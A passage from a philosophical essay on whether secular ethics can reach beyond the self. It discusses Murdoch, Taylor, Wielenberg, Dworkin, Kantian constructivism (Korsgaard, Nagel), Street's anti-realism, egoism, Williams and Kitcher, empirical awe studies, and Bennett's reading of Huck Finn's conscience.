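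The last two steps are hard to accept as they stand. People can tell that one tree is taller than another without any idea of perfect height. Murdoch could reply that M, unlike someone comparing trees, has an ideal to aim at, because she is trying to see D justly and can always do so more fully. But an ideal can guide people even if it exists only as an ideal. Gomes doubts that Murdoch's original essay relies much on the reality of the Good. He thinks it relies mainly on the human capacity to attend, which lets people see things that move them to act. On this reading, M's new view of D still counts as a correction even if the argument for the Good fails.

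Basil Mitchell, who held a chair in the philosophy of the Christian religion at Oxford, argued that secular moralists like Murdoch relied on ideas inherited from religion. He did so in his Gifford Lectures of 1974–75, published as *Morality: Religious and Secular* (1980). In the fifth lecture, *Two Secular Critics of Humanist Ethics*, he remarks that the Good looks like "a severely attenuated God" and compares it to the smile of the Cheshire Cat.

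Mitchell has better arguments than the one from resemblance. For Plato and for Christians, he says, the highest standard came with an account of human nature and its place in the universe, which explained what the virtues were and why. Murdoch keeps the standard but rejects the account. In his next lecture, *The Dilemma of the Traditional Conscience*, he adds that by denying life any purpose she breaks with Plato as completely as with Christianity. As a result, the Good gives no guidance when clear-sighted people see different things. Homer and Shakespeare both write without self-concern, but the scenes in which Achilles receives Priam, whose son he killed, and Lear is reconciled with Cordelia belong to "different moral worlds".

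Mitchell also denies that selflessness guarantees concern for others, because "lack of interest in self may spring from lack of interest in selves." Scientists put aside their own wishes when they study data, but people don't want their friends to treat them with the same detachment. Tolstoy had a relentless ego, yet his novels are full of compassion.

Murdoch can answer this last point, because she asked for a loving gaze, not just a detached one. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, is very perceptive about other people's vanity and uses what he sees to hurt them. But if love has to be there already, unselfing alone doesn't make anyone good, and looking at a kestrel can't supply the love. Mitchell's complaint about emptiness is also partly right, because the idea of the Good can't settle a choice between Homer and Shakespeare. But M's problem was that she had not looked properly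 at D, and what she needed was in D rather than in a theory of the universe.

The charge that Murdoch borrowed from Christianity is weaker, for the same reason that Nietzsche's complaint about George Eliot is. She openly took her language from Christianity, but her ideas may now have other support. In *Transition to a Religious Ethic; Morality and World-views*, Mitchell himself accepts that a morality entangled with Christianity need not depend on it logically, and that some secular view might do as well.

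Murdoch can't preserve the believer's relationship with God, because the Good is not a conscious being who might answer a prayer. In *The Self, the Good Life and the Transcendent*, Cottingham questions the assumption that a spiritual quest might equally well have God, morality or the Good as its goal. In place of an answer to prayer, Murdoch offers the energy people seem to receive from outside themselves when they look at something beautiful or, in an example Gomes adds, when they become aware of what someone they love needs. A determined Freudian will say that this energy was the person's own. Murdoch has no proof otherwise and relies on ordinary experience.

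### Why choosing is not enough

Murdoch argued against the view that human choice gives things their value. Charles Taylor, who drew on her work, tried to show that this view defeats itself. He addresses people who already care about being true to themselves, and asks what must be the case for that to matter.

Taylor argues that people who want to define themselves have to find something significant in what sets them apart. A man might be the only person alive with exactly 3,732 hairs, but that doesn't define him, and he can't make it significant by deciding that it is. It would be different if he could play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata as no other pianist can. If someone announced that the most significant action in life was wiggling one's toes in warm mud, we would not know what he meant until he explained himself, perhaps by saying that mud is the element of the world spirit. His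 explanation could be wrong, so feeling that something is significant can't be enough to make it so. Significance needs a background of things that matter, which Taylor calls a horizon.

He then applies this to choice itself. Some people say their lives have significance because they chose them. But they also think it is nobler to shape one's own life than to drift with the crowd, and they don't think this is true only because they decided it was. They also need some choices to matter more than others, since no choice would be significant if every option were worthy just because someone chose it. Ordering steak and fries instead of poutine, for example, doesn't make anyone a heroic self-creator.

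Taylor's most practical example is the defence of homosexuality. If its defenders say only that any freely chosen orientation is as good as any other, they make it seem as trivial as a preference for blonds, when they meant to claim that it is important and equal in worth to heterosexuality. Taylor thinks they should appeal to what homosexual and heterosexual lives are like.

He says he has shown that some issues beyond the self are indispensable, but not which ones. His candidates include the call of God alongside history, nature, citizenship and the needs of other people.

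The argument works well against the view that a single person can make something important by decree. It is weaker against the view that people make things important together. Taylor allows that having 3,732 hairs could be significant in a society that held that number sacred, which suggests that a horizon might be something people have made, even if no individual can undo it. A defender of the stronger claim has to say that some things would matter even if no society had ever thought they did.

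### Moral facts with nothing behind them

Erik Wielenberg, an American philosopher, makes that claim in *Robust Ethics* (2014). He holds that some moral truths, such as that pain is bad in itself, are basic. They could not have been otherwise, and nothing in nature or beyond it makes them true. He also thinks that moral properties, such as being bad or having rights, are neither physical nor supernatural, and that a thing has them because of its other features. On this view, the dying man's fear directly makes his situation bad, whether or not any god disapproves of it.

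On Wielenberg's account, moral properties do not cause anything, including our beliefs about them, so it is not obvious how anyone could know moral facts. He answers that moral beliefs and facts can match because the same mental capacities explain both. Evolution gave human beings minds that can reason, and people with such minds tend to believe that there are things others may not do to them. He thinks that having such a mind also gives a creature rights, so it is not a coincidence that the belief is true.

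Wielenberg's account directly answers Angus Ritchie's puzzle about why evolved creatures should have true moral beliefs, but it assumes that minds like ours confer rights, which is one of the beliefs in question. A tribe that thought only its own members had rights could argue in a similar way that evolution produced tribal loyalty and that membership of the tribe confers rights. Wielenberg can reply that all defences of human faculties are circular somewhere, since nobody can check eyesight without looking. That is true, and his view is therefore no worse off than many others, but the reply gives a doubter no reason to accept it.

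The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar position with less metaphysics. In *Religion Without God* (2013), he argued that religion goes deeper than belief in God, so atheists can be religious too. In his sense, a religious person believes that human life has objective importance, that everyone has a responsibility to live well, and that the universe is sublime in itself, not merely in our eyes.

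Dworkin thought that truths about value need no special objects or properties to make them true. He compared them to mathematics, where people support one claim with others and cannot check the whole from outside. He thought we know that cruelty is wrong because our conviction that it is wrong survives reflection and fits with our other convictions. He accepted that this would not persuade someone who lacked those convictions.

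He also argued that God could not supply the foundation. The existence of a god, even one who made the world, is a fact about what there is, and no such fact implies anything about what is good without a further principle of value, such as that creatures ought to obey a just creator. So the believer also relies on a value that God's existence does not provide. This is a strong objection to the idea that God creates obligations simply by being in charge. It is less effective against Robert Adams, who identifies goodness with likeness to God and so denies that God is a neutral fact to which a value must be added.

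Theists and atheists both reach something they can't explain further. Wielenberg says that theists have basic moral facts of their own, such as that God is good or deserves worship, so they can't object to basic facts as such. They can still say that theirs are a better place for explanation to end, because one God might account for many duties at once, whereas an atheist seems to be left with many separate duties and no shared explanation for them.

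In his seventh lecture, Mitchell presses this point against intuitionists, who hold that people simply see which duties they have. He complains that intuitionists cannot say why we have these duties and not others, or how the duties are connected. He adds that they do not explain why seeing that an act is right should give anyone a motive to do it.

The first complaint applies to Wielenberg only in part. He can explain many particular duties by a few basic facts about suffering and rights, though he can't explain why those basic facts hold. The second is a bigger problem for him, because a person might recognize such a fact and not be moved by it. Murdoch has a better answer. Kieran Setiya (2013), in *Murdoch on the Sovereignty of Good*, argues that on her view fully grasping a moral concept is enough to give someone a reason to act. On this view, a man who says he knows another person is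 in agony but sees no reason to help has not yet understood what he is saying. This may be too hopeful, since Julius King seems to understand people's pain without seeing a reason to relieve it.

Where an explanation of goodness should stop depends on what else a person has reason to believe. For someone already convinced that there is a God, it is simpler to let God explain goodness too. Someone who is not convinced would be adding an enormous claim about the universe to explain why a man's terror is bad, when the terror itself seems enough to explain it. But the unbeliever still has to accept moral truths that are unlike anything in science. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher who thought that there were no objective values, called such values "queer", and many secular people find his doubt more persuasive than anything in theology.

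### Awe, the small self and the origin of values

Whether self-concern loosens in the way Murdoch described is partly a question for psychologists. Piff, Dietze, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known experiments, five studies with 2,078 participants in all. In *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior*, they define awe as a response to something so vast that it goes beyond a person's usual ways of understanding the world.

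The first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,519 Americans. People who said they often felt awe gave more to a stranger in a sharing game, even after the researchers accounted for other emotions such as compassion. This result is only a correlation, but the next three studies induced awe by asking people to recall an experience of it or by showing them video clips. Awe led to more ethical answers to hypothetical dilemmas (75 people), more generosity (254 people), and more concern for others in the values people endorsed (140 people).

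In the last study, 90 students stood on the Berkeley campus and looked up for a minute at a grove of tall eucalyptus trees or at a tall building. An experimenter then dropped some pens, pretending it was an accident. Students who had looked at the trees picked up more pens and felt less entitled to special treatment. Across the experiments, people's reports of feeling small statistically accounted for part of the effects.

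Later work has mostly extended these findings rather than repeated the studies exactly. *Awe, the Diminished Self, and Collective Engagement* (Bai, Maruskin, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reported six studies with 2,137 people, in which awe shrank the sense of self in both individualist and collectivist cultures, though by different amounts. *Awe Sparks Prosociality in Children* (Stamkou, Brummelman, Dunham and colleagues, 2023) reported two preregistered studies of 159 and 353 children aged eight to thirteen. Children who watched an awe-inspiring film clip were more likely to donate their earnings to refugees than children who watched a joyful or neutral one. The psychologist Dacher Keltner is an author of all three papers, so replications by independent teams would be stronger evidence than another study from the same group.

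The findings partly support Murdoch. Looking at a tree can make people feel less important without any religious teaching, and they may be slightly more helpful afterwards. But picking up pens is a small favour, and the effect of a minute's looking is weak evidence about character. The experiments also don't show what happens to people without religion, because some of the participants may have been religious. Valdesolo and Graham (2014), in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, even found that inducing awe increased people's belief in supernatural forces.

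Feeling small also differs somewhat from what Murdoch had in mind. She valued seeing the kestrel clearly, and the bird was not vast. M needed patience and some unwelcome thoughts about herself to change her mind about D. These experiments don't test whether awe makes anyone fairer to a relative they dislike.

In *The Genesis of Values* (1997), the German sociologist Hans Joas argues that people acquire their deepest values through experiences of self-formation and self-transcendence, rather than by choice or reasoning. In self-transcendence, something seizes a person and carries them beyond their usual boundaries. Afterwards, it seems obviously good to them, and they feel bound to it without feeling any less free. Joas is a Catholic, but he does not think that all such experiences are religious. People can have them in prayer, and also when they fall in love, lose themselves in a crowd or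 stand before a landscape. They then interpret them using the ideas their culture offers, so one person may find God where another finds nature or humanity.

If Joas is right, secular people can acquire commitments that they experience as coming from outside them, much as believers do. But his theory explains only how people come to hold a value, which he separates from whether the value is justified. A fascist militant who gave up everything for his cause, for example, may have felt all that Joas describes, even though the cause was unjustified.

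## Views on which moral standards come from those who hold them

A fascist militant can feel as strongly called to a cause as a saint, so something other than the feeling has to make one cause good and the other bad. Iris Murdoch and Erik Wielenberg looked for it in a reality that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, while constructivists look for it in the people who do the valuing.

The view that moral standards come from those who hold them seems to confirm religious critics' suspicion that secular ethics cannot reach beyond the self. Whether it does depends on what a person's values commit her to. Kantians think that anyone who values anything must, if she thinks it through, value other people. Humeans, who follow David Hume, think this depends on what she happens to care about, and accept that someone could consistently care about nothing decent.

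### Giving oneself a law

Kant held that the source of moral obligation is autonomy, which means giving a law to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, reasons for being moral on this view come from our nature as rational agents, not from our interests or desires, so they bind every rational being.

Kant's reasoning in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from freedom. A free will can't be governed by anything outside it, and Kant counts even a person's own desires as outside the will. But someone who acted on no principle would not be acting for a reason. So the will needs a law and has to supply it, and nothing about this law is fixed in advance except that it must be a law. Kant concludes that people should act only on maxims they could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the principle behind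 an act, including what the person does it for. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard illustrates this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) with a case from Plato. Someone who refuses to return a borrowed weapon because its owner has gone mad acts on a different maxim from someone who refuses because they want to keep it.

In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay, so he considers making a false promise. His maxim is to borrow money on a false promise whenever he is short of it. He then has to imagine this as a law that everyone follows. People in need would always promise to repay, and lenders would know not to believe them. A false promise would then not get him the money he wants, so he can't will the maxim as a law and also will to act on it.

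Kant objects that the liar's plan works only if other people keep a rule that he breaks, and that his only ground for making himself an exception is that it suits him. The objection doesn't depend on one lie destroying trust, which it almost certainly won't.

The nurse who considers going home at seven would face a slightly different test. Everyone could leave the dying alone without anything becoming impossible. But Kant argues that a prosperous man who helps nobody can't will his indifference as a universal law, because there will be times when he needs help himself. A tough-minded nurse might answer that she is willing to die alone. Kant would have to reply that no creature as dependent as a human being can sincerely will never to receive help with anything.

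The test gives odd results if people can describe their maxims as they please. The borrower might say his maxim is to deceive lenders with a certain surname on a certain date, which everyone could do without harming the practice of promising. Kantians answer that the surname isn't among his reasons for lying, so it isn't part of his real maxim. Harmless maxims can also fail the test. A woman who buys her Christmas presents in January because the shops are cheap and empty couldn't do so if everybody did. So the test is good for exposing people who exempt themselves from rules they rely on, but applying it takes judgment.

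Korsgaard points to a deeper gap in Kant's argument, which shows that a free will must act on some law but not whom that law must cover. A person could make it her law to act on whatever desire she has at the moment, or to promote her own interests over the course of her life. Only a law that all rational beings could agree to act on together would be a moral law, and reaching it takes a further argument.

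### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard's own argument begins with the human ability to notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, where an animal would just pursue what it wants. To answer, people need some idea of who they are. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have a jumble of them, such as friend, nurse or member of a religion. These identities bring obligations, which is why people say things like "I couldn't live with myself if I did that."

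Elizabeth Anscombe thought it absurd to talk of legislating for oneself, because a legislator needs superior power. Korsgaard answers that reflection gives each person a double nature. The thinking self commands, and the acting self can disobey but will suffer guilt and remorse if it does. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, objected that anyone who makes a law can normally repeal it. The best answer is probably that people can't give up their identities at will. To be free of her obligation to the dying man, the nurse would have to stop seeing herself as someone who looks after patients, and wanting to catch the bus isn't enough to make that happen.

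Cohen also imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and who feels bound to do hideous things when the code requires them. Korsgaard accepts that he has an obligation of a kind, but thinks that further reflection would make him give up the role. Her argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. A reflective person can act only on desires that she endorses as reasons.
2. She can endorse them only if she has some practical identity that she values.
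3. She needs such an identity because she is human, and not because she is a nurse or a Mafioso.
4. If she treats any of her identities as giving her reasons, she must therefore value her own humanity, which is the source of them all.
5. She must also value the humanity of everyone else.

The fourth step rests on the idea that whatever gives things their value must itself have value. This is not true of sources in general, since a cook can make a meal delicious without being delicious. Korsgaard's later paper *Valuing Our Humanity* puts the point differently, arguing that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express a value that we necessarily place on ourselves. This is more plausible, but many people pursue things while thinking rather little of themselves, and a person can devote her life to saving a forest because she values the forest.

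Sharon Street, another American constructivist, objects that Korsgaard asks a question with no answer. Korsgaard imagines someone who steps back from all her particular values and asks whether it really matters what human beings do. Street thinks a person can question any of her values by relying on others, but if she suspends all of them at once, she has no standard for a good answer, as if she had asked whether a building is taller without saying than what.

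Whether this ethics reaches beyond the self depends mostly on the step from "my humanity" to "yours". Many philosophers have tried to justify that step by appealing to consistency, arguing that if my humanity makes my desires into reasons, yours must do the same for your desires. Korsgaard herself accepts the standard objection that consistency forces me to admit only that your humanity gives *you* reasons, and we could each go on acting on our own reasons. She adds that even if the appeal worked, it would show only that I owe it to myself, not to you, to treat you well. Susan Wolf made a similar complaint about Robert Adams.

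Korsgaard argues that reasons were never private. She draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could ever understand. If a word meant whatever sensation made me feel like using it, I could never use it wrongly, and then it would not mean anything. Korsgaard thinks people share reasons as they share meanings. When someone hears her name called in the street, she can walk on, but now she is ignoring somebody, and she will usually feel that she owes an excuse. When a student asks a teacher for a meeting, the two of them look for a time that suits both, rather than each calculating privately and then announcing the result. Korsgaard thinks even an animal's cries can oblige us in this way.

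This is an attractive picture of ordinary life, but it seems to use "public" in two senses, first for reasons that others can understand and then for reasons that others share. Even if nobody can have a reason that no one else could understand, it doesn't follow that anyone who understands my reason has it too. A chess player has to understand why her opponent wants to protect his king, and this gives her no reason to help him. A torturer needs to recognize his victim's pleas as pleas, which he can do without taking them as reasons to stop. Korsgaard admits in a note that, strictly speaking, other people's demands, like our own desires, appear to us only as candidates for being reasons. A person who has to consider a stranger's plea must still take into account more than her own wishes, but she may turn the plea down.

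Some philosophers accept Korsgaard's conclusion but argue for it differently. *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* replaces her claim about public reasons with one about human sentiments. David Velleman, in *Sociality and Solitude*, agrees with Kant that morality is chiefly about valuing persons, but thinks this comes from human nature rather than the requirements of pure reason. On either view, a creature with a different nature might be under no pressure to value others.

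### One person among others

Korsgaard borrows from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) at the crucial point in her argument. Nagel uses "altruism" to mean everyday acts of consideration rather than heroic sacrifice. His examples, quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, include telling someone that he has a flat tire or a wasp on his hamburger. Nagel wanted to show that seeing no reason to do such things would be irrational.

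Nagel began with prudence. A man who knows that he will be in pain next week has a reason to prevent it now, even if he feels no desire to. If he sees no such reason, he is failing to treat the present as one time among others that are equally real. Nagel thought that someone who sees no reason to prevent another person's pain makes a similar mistake by failing to treat himself as one person among others who are equally real.

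Korsgaard's *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) sets out the central argument. Suppose I am tormenting a stranger, who asks how I would like it if someone did that to me. I imagine it and find that I would not only dislike it but resent it. Resentment involves the thought that my tormentor has a reason to stop, which is simply that I don't like what he is doing. Since I am nobody in particular to him, just a person, I already believe that a person's pain gives other people a reason to stop causing it, and I have to apply this to the stranger.

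The argument appeals to something nearly everyone thinks, and it doesn't depend on God or on anything peculiar to the person who hears it. Its weak point is its appeal to resentment. A determined egoist could say that he would hate being tormented and would fight back, but that his tormentor would have no reason to stop. He would still accept that other people are real, that each has reasons of their own, and that the stranger's pain gives the stranger a reason to escape. Nagel tried to prove that this position is a disguised form of solipsism, the belief that only oneself exists. Nicholas Sturgeon attacked the proof in 1974, and Nagel gave it up.

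Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, imagines an impersonal being that knows every fact about everyone, including how each person's life feels from inside, and that controls what they all do. It has no reason to favour person A over person B. If it then woke up as A, it would seem to have gained a reason to put A first, but Thomas argues that it would have learned nothing, since it already knew what being A feels like.

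The egoist can answer this ingenious argument without claiming to have learned anything. He thinks that *being* A gives a person reason to look after A, just as being somebody's mother gives a woman reasons that a well-informed stranger doesn't have. Thomas also stresses that having no reason to favour anyone is different from having a reason to help everyone. If he is right, someone he convinced could conclude that nobody's interests, including her own, provide reasons.

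Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of this kind must fail. Nagel later insisted instead on how strange the egoist's doubt is. *The limits of objectivity* describes a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one. But he can't see how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to get some. Nagel calls the question crazy. Most people will agree, and they already have the reason that the dying man's fear gives the nurse, but the example offers nothing to someone who disagrees.

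Nagel also came to think that not every reason one person has is a reason for others. If a man wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to climb it, but strangers don't have a reason to help him. On this later view, things like pain do give other people a reason to help, but people are still free to care about much that matters only to them.

### The consistent Caligula

Street thinks no Kantian argument of this kind can succeed, because the activity of valuing does not by itself commit anyone to particular values. She holds that a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's own values together with the facts. People can therefore feel like doing something they have no reason to do. A man who values his health and wrongly believes that a tonic will improve it has no reason to drink it. A woman who thinks she should avenge an insult may discover that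 revenge would wreck things she cares about far more. Valuing also has built-in rules. Someone who says that she must catch the nine o'clock train and has to leave now to catch it, but that she has no reason at all to leave, hasn't really judged that she must catch it.

People with appalling values can satisfy these rules. Allan Gibbard, in a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures, introduced an imaginary Caligula whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He has his facts right, his plans are consistent, and he has no other values to conflict with his cruelty. Street calls him ideally coherent. On her view, he has most reason to torture people, and if he lets a victim go out of laziness, he makes a mistake by his own standard.

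Street accepts this partly because of an argument in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If there are moral truths independent of all our attitudes, either selection had nothing to do with them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them, or selection somehow led us to track them. Street finds the second option scientifically poor, since it is simpler to suppose that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants. She concludes that we should stop thinking of moral truth as independent of us, whereas Angus Ritchie used a similar puzzle as a reason to believe in God.

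*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) also argues that Caligula is less familiar than he seems. The cruel people we know about want respect, company or safety, and they usually deceive themselves about their victims, so their own values often give them reason to stop. Someone who had none of these wants and did not deceive himself would be more like a visitor from another planet than a human tyrant. Jocelyn Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* (2020) defends a related view in which values people have come to share through history play a part alongside evolution, which would make such a person even stranger.

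Nobody has to tolerate him either. Our values give us reason to stop him, lock him up and call him wicked. But we can't truthfully say that he has a reason to stop torturing people which he has failed to notice. Many people take moral condemnation to mean exactly that, and they will think that accepting Street's view means giving up morality and keeping only its enforcement. The view also applies to more ordinary cases. It implies that if a hospital porter has no concern for strangers, and nothing else he values would lead him to acquire any, he has no reason to sit with a dying man for five minutes.

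Street's view doesn't change what caring people care about. It matters to the nurse that the man isn't frightened, so her reasons are about him. But her ethics reaches beyond herself because of her upbringing and her species, and she can't claim that reason would have led her there anyway. The arguments that it would have done so have fared badly, so Street's view may be right.

### Egoists, who keep the content too

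Ethical egoists hold that the right aim for each person is that person's own good. Their ethics is about the self, and they see nothing wrong with that. *Debunking the Supernaturalism That Haunts Secular Ethics*, an essay in the Ayn Rand Institute's journal *New Ideal*, reverses the religious critic's charge by arguing that impartiality is the part of secular morality that depends on religion. Its evidence is that Kant grew up as a Pietist, John Rawls nearly entered the Episcopal clergy, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote of "the point of view of the universe", although a universe without God has no point of view.

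The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand argued that only living things face the alternative of existing or not, and that they have to act in certain ways to go on existing. She thought good and bad make sense only because of this, so a person's own life is the one end that can justify their actions. In her view, honesty, justice and productiveness are virtues because people need them to live well. Rand admitted that this guides only those who choose to live. She saw no earthly reason why anyone should live for the sake of others.

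The biographical evidence is no better than Nietzsche's argument about George Eliot. Rand's argument proves less than she wanted. A person has to be alive to value anything, but she also has to breathe, and breathing is not the purpose of everything she does. Parents who risk their lives for a child are not confused about what values are. Sidgwick pointed out that anyone who demands a reason to care about others can also be asked for a reason to care about herself in thirty years' time.

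None of this refutes egoism, which Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, calls "a wicked doctrine that is wickedly hard to refute". But the other views here don't support it either. On these views, standards come from people who value things, and people value their friends, their work and the relief of strangers' pain. An egoist needs the extra claim that people ought to value these things only for their own benefit, which neither Korsgaard nor Street accepts.

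### A human point of view without apology

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) argued that the search for a standard outside human life was mistaken. Some people who lose their belief in God conclude that human beings are insignificant. Williams says they confuse failing a test of cosmic importance with there being no such test. If the universe has no point of view, it can't consider us insignificant. For Williams, our activities matter from our own point of view and need no outside approval to matter.

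Williams applies this to the charge of speciesism, which the philosopher Peter Singer and others bring against people who favour human beings just because they are human. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first checking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Singer thinks this preference for humans is like racism unless we can name some relevant property, such as rationality, to justify it. Williams asks why rationality should count and being human should not. If rationality counts because we happen to care about it, being human can count for the same reason. If it counts because the world is simply better for containing rational creatures, the argument again relies on the cosmic point of view.

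Many utilitarians appeal to an ideal observer who takes in all suffering and weighs it equally. Williams wonders whether they have imagined what this would be like. Anyone who felt every creature's pain, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable, and if she acted on it she would destroy the planet. People can extend their sympathies to strangers and animals, and Williams thinks they have reason to, but they do so from within a human life, because humaneness is a human disposition.

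Williams's last example concerns wise, benevolent and fair aliens who conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove humans. Some people might think they ought in principle to agree with the aliens. Williams says the only question left to ask these people seems to be "Which side are you on?"

This argument is very effective against the idea that human concern needs approval from the cosmos. It does less to show that we direct our concern as we should. We can judge only as human beings, but it doesn't follow that we should favour human beings, just as it doesn't follow from my seeing only with my own eyes that I should look at myself. Loyalty to one's own side also has a bad record among human groups. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without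 such claims. He adds that other animals can't take part in the argument at all. Julian Savulescu objected that this underestimates the similarity with racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Christopher Grau defends Williams against Savulescu in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Savulescu's point about arbitrariness has some force, but it would have more if he could describe a non-arbitrary starting point without relying on things human beings care about.

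In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the British philosopher Philip Kitcher describes ethics as something people invented tens of thousands of years ago. Our ancestors lived in small bands and cared about one another enough to stay together, but not reliably enough to avoid constant quarrels. They began to agree on rules to make up for these failures of altruism, and their descendants have been revising the rules ever since. Kitcher thinks people can make ethical progress without approaching a preexisting truth, much as engineers improve a machine by removing its faults. In *Life After Faith* (2014), he defends a secular humanism on this basis and argues that a finite life gets meaning largely from what it contributes to other lives.

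On this account, the standard comes from people, but no one person can declare a rule successful. One objection is that a band can also end its quarrels by terrorizing its weaker members into silence. Kitcher answers that proposals should have to survive a discussion among everyone they affect, in which the participants have accurate information and care about one another. Most people will like that requirement, but it assumes that everyone's voice counts, which an oppressor would deny.

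A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that the lack of a transcendent source is an advantage. If human beings matter because of something higher, their interests can always be sacrificed to it, as Isaac's nearly were when Abraham prepared to kill him. The writer concedes that nations and ideologies have demanded similar sacrifices without appealing to God, so only secular views that keep their attention on people and animals have this advantage.

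### Socrates' question about human judges

Socrates' question about the gods also applies to human judges. Suppose that ideal judges, who know all the facts and think clearly, approve of the nurse's staying. If they approve because staying is right, they are only reliably detecting a standard that does not come from them, as realists believe. If staying is right because they approve, then cruelty would seem to be right if they approved of it.

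A theory can avoid this problem by giving the judges traits, such as benevolence or fairness, that would keep them from approving of cruelty. But it then assumes that those traits are good. Some constructivists accept this. Selim Berker's teaching handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) follows Street in separating restricted constructivism from the thoroughgoing kind. Rawls, for example, builds fairness into the conditions under which people choose principles of justice. He can explain a good deal about justice that way, but not why fairness matters.

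A thoroughgoing constructivist has to say that acts are right because rational judges approve of them, and then explain why that approval isn't arbitrary. Korsgaard's explanation is similar to Adams's, but she appeals to the nature of agency, which we did not choose, instead of God's nature. If it is impossible to act for reasons without valuing humanity, no rational judge could approve of cruelty, so we need not worry that such approval would make cruelty right. This reply is sound if her argument that agents must value humanity is sound, but the step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours is doubtful, which weakens both the argument and the reply.

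Street must allow that someone could approve of cruelty, but she can say that approving of something at a given moment doesn't make it right, since the rest of the person's values may condemn it. She can also ask whose values we are using to judge cruelty. By the values we actually have, torture would be just as bad in a world where everyone applauded it, because the victims would suffer just as much. Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher with a related theory, has long argued that kicking a dog is wrong because of the dog's pain, not because we disapprove of it. Similarly, the nurse can think that the man's loneliness matters without thinking that her concern is what makes it matter.

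That answers the crudest form of the objection. But Street does say that the people in that other world would have reason to torture, provided that their values really were fully consistent. A critic can then ask us a question like Leibniz's about praising God, namely why we should be pleased at being better than Caligula when we have used our own values as the measure. Street thinks there is no other measure.

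## Whether relying on one's own conception of goodness makes morality parochial

If people can test their values only against other values of their own, a whole community might share a mistake and never find it. Religious critics of secular ethics call this problem parochialism, which means treating the outlook or interests of one's own group as the measure for everyone. Realists face it as much as constructivists do. In Iris Murdoch's example, believing in a standard outside the self would not have helped the mother-in-law notice a snobbery that everyone around her shared.

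Here is the worry in steps:

1. When I judge what is good, I use my own conception of goodness.
2. My culture formed that conception.
3. When I check the conception for errors, I have to use it again.
4. So any error that my culture put into it will stay hidden from me.

The first step is true of everybody, including people who defer to a prophet, since they have judged that this prophet deserves it. The second is roughly true, but it makes cultures sound more uniform than they are. Jensen (2011), in *The Cultural Development of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics*, describes interviews with 80 religious liberals and conservatives in India and the United States. On whether a terminally ill person may commit suicide, conservatives in both countries often said that the decision belongs to God, while many liberals in both said that nobody should have to bear such pain. Within each group, Indians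 and Americans differed little. Eighty people is a small sample, and Jensen counts a religious community as a culture, so her interviews don't show that anyone formed their outlook independently of their upbringing. But they suggest that people in the same country are often brought up with different outlooks.

The third step is the weakest. "I have to use it again" could mean that I use some or all of my conception, and the conclusion follows only if I use all of it. But a conception of goodness has many parts, including principles, judgments about particular cases, habits of sympathy and beliefs about the facts, and these can conflict. A slaveholder might think that cruelty is wrong and also that enslaved mothers soon get over losing their children. Watching a slave auction could refute the second belief, and the first would then count against slavery.

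People can discover local errors in their own conception of goodness, though they may not if the same error runs through every relevant part of their outlook or if nothing ever brings those parts into conflict. A conception learned in one community also doesn't have to be limited to that community in content. For example, a child can learn from her own village that strangers matter as much as villagers do.

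### Huck Finn's conscience

The best-known example of correction from inside comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy from the slave state of Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) uses the story to study conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality, by which he means only one whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

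As Huck and Jim near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck begins to feel guilty. He thinks that Miss Watson never harmed him, and he is helping her property run away. Then Jim says that if he can't buy his children out of slavery he will steal them, and Huck is shocked that his friend would rob a man Huck doesn't even know. He decides to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". But as he paddles off to do it, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He believes he did wrong out of weakness.

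Bennett points out that Huck's arguments, about property, gratitude and harm, all favor returning Jim. When Jim thanks him, Huck feels sick, but he doesn't come up with a counterargument about loyalty to friends. Twain later described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience".

Sympathy corrects Huck's actions but not his moral beliefs. Afterwards he decides that doing right is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest. It doesn't occur to him that slavery might be wrong, or that helping a man escape it isn't theft because nobody can own him. To think that, he would need to examine the values he grew up with, something the psychologist Robert Kegan associates with a "self-authoring" stage of adult development.

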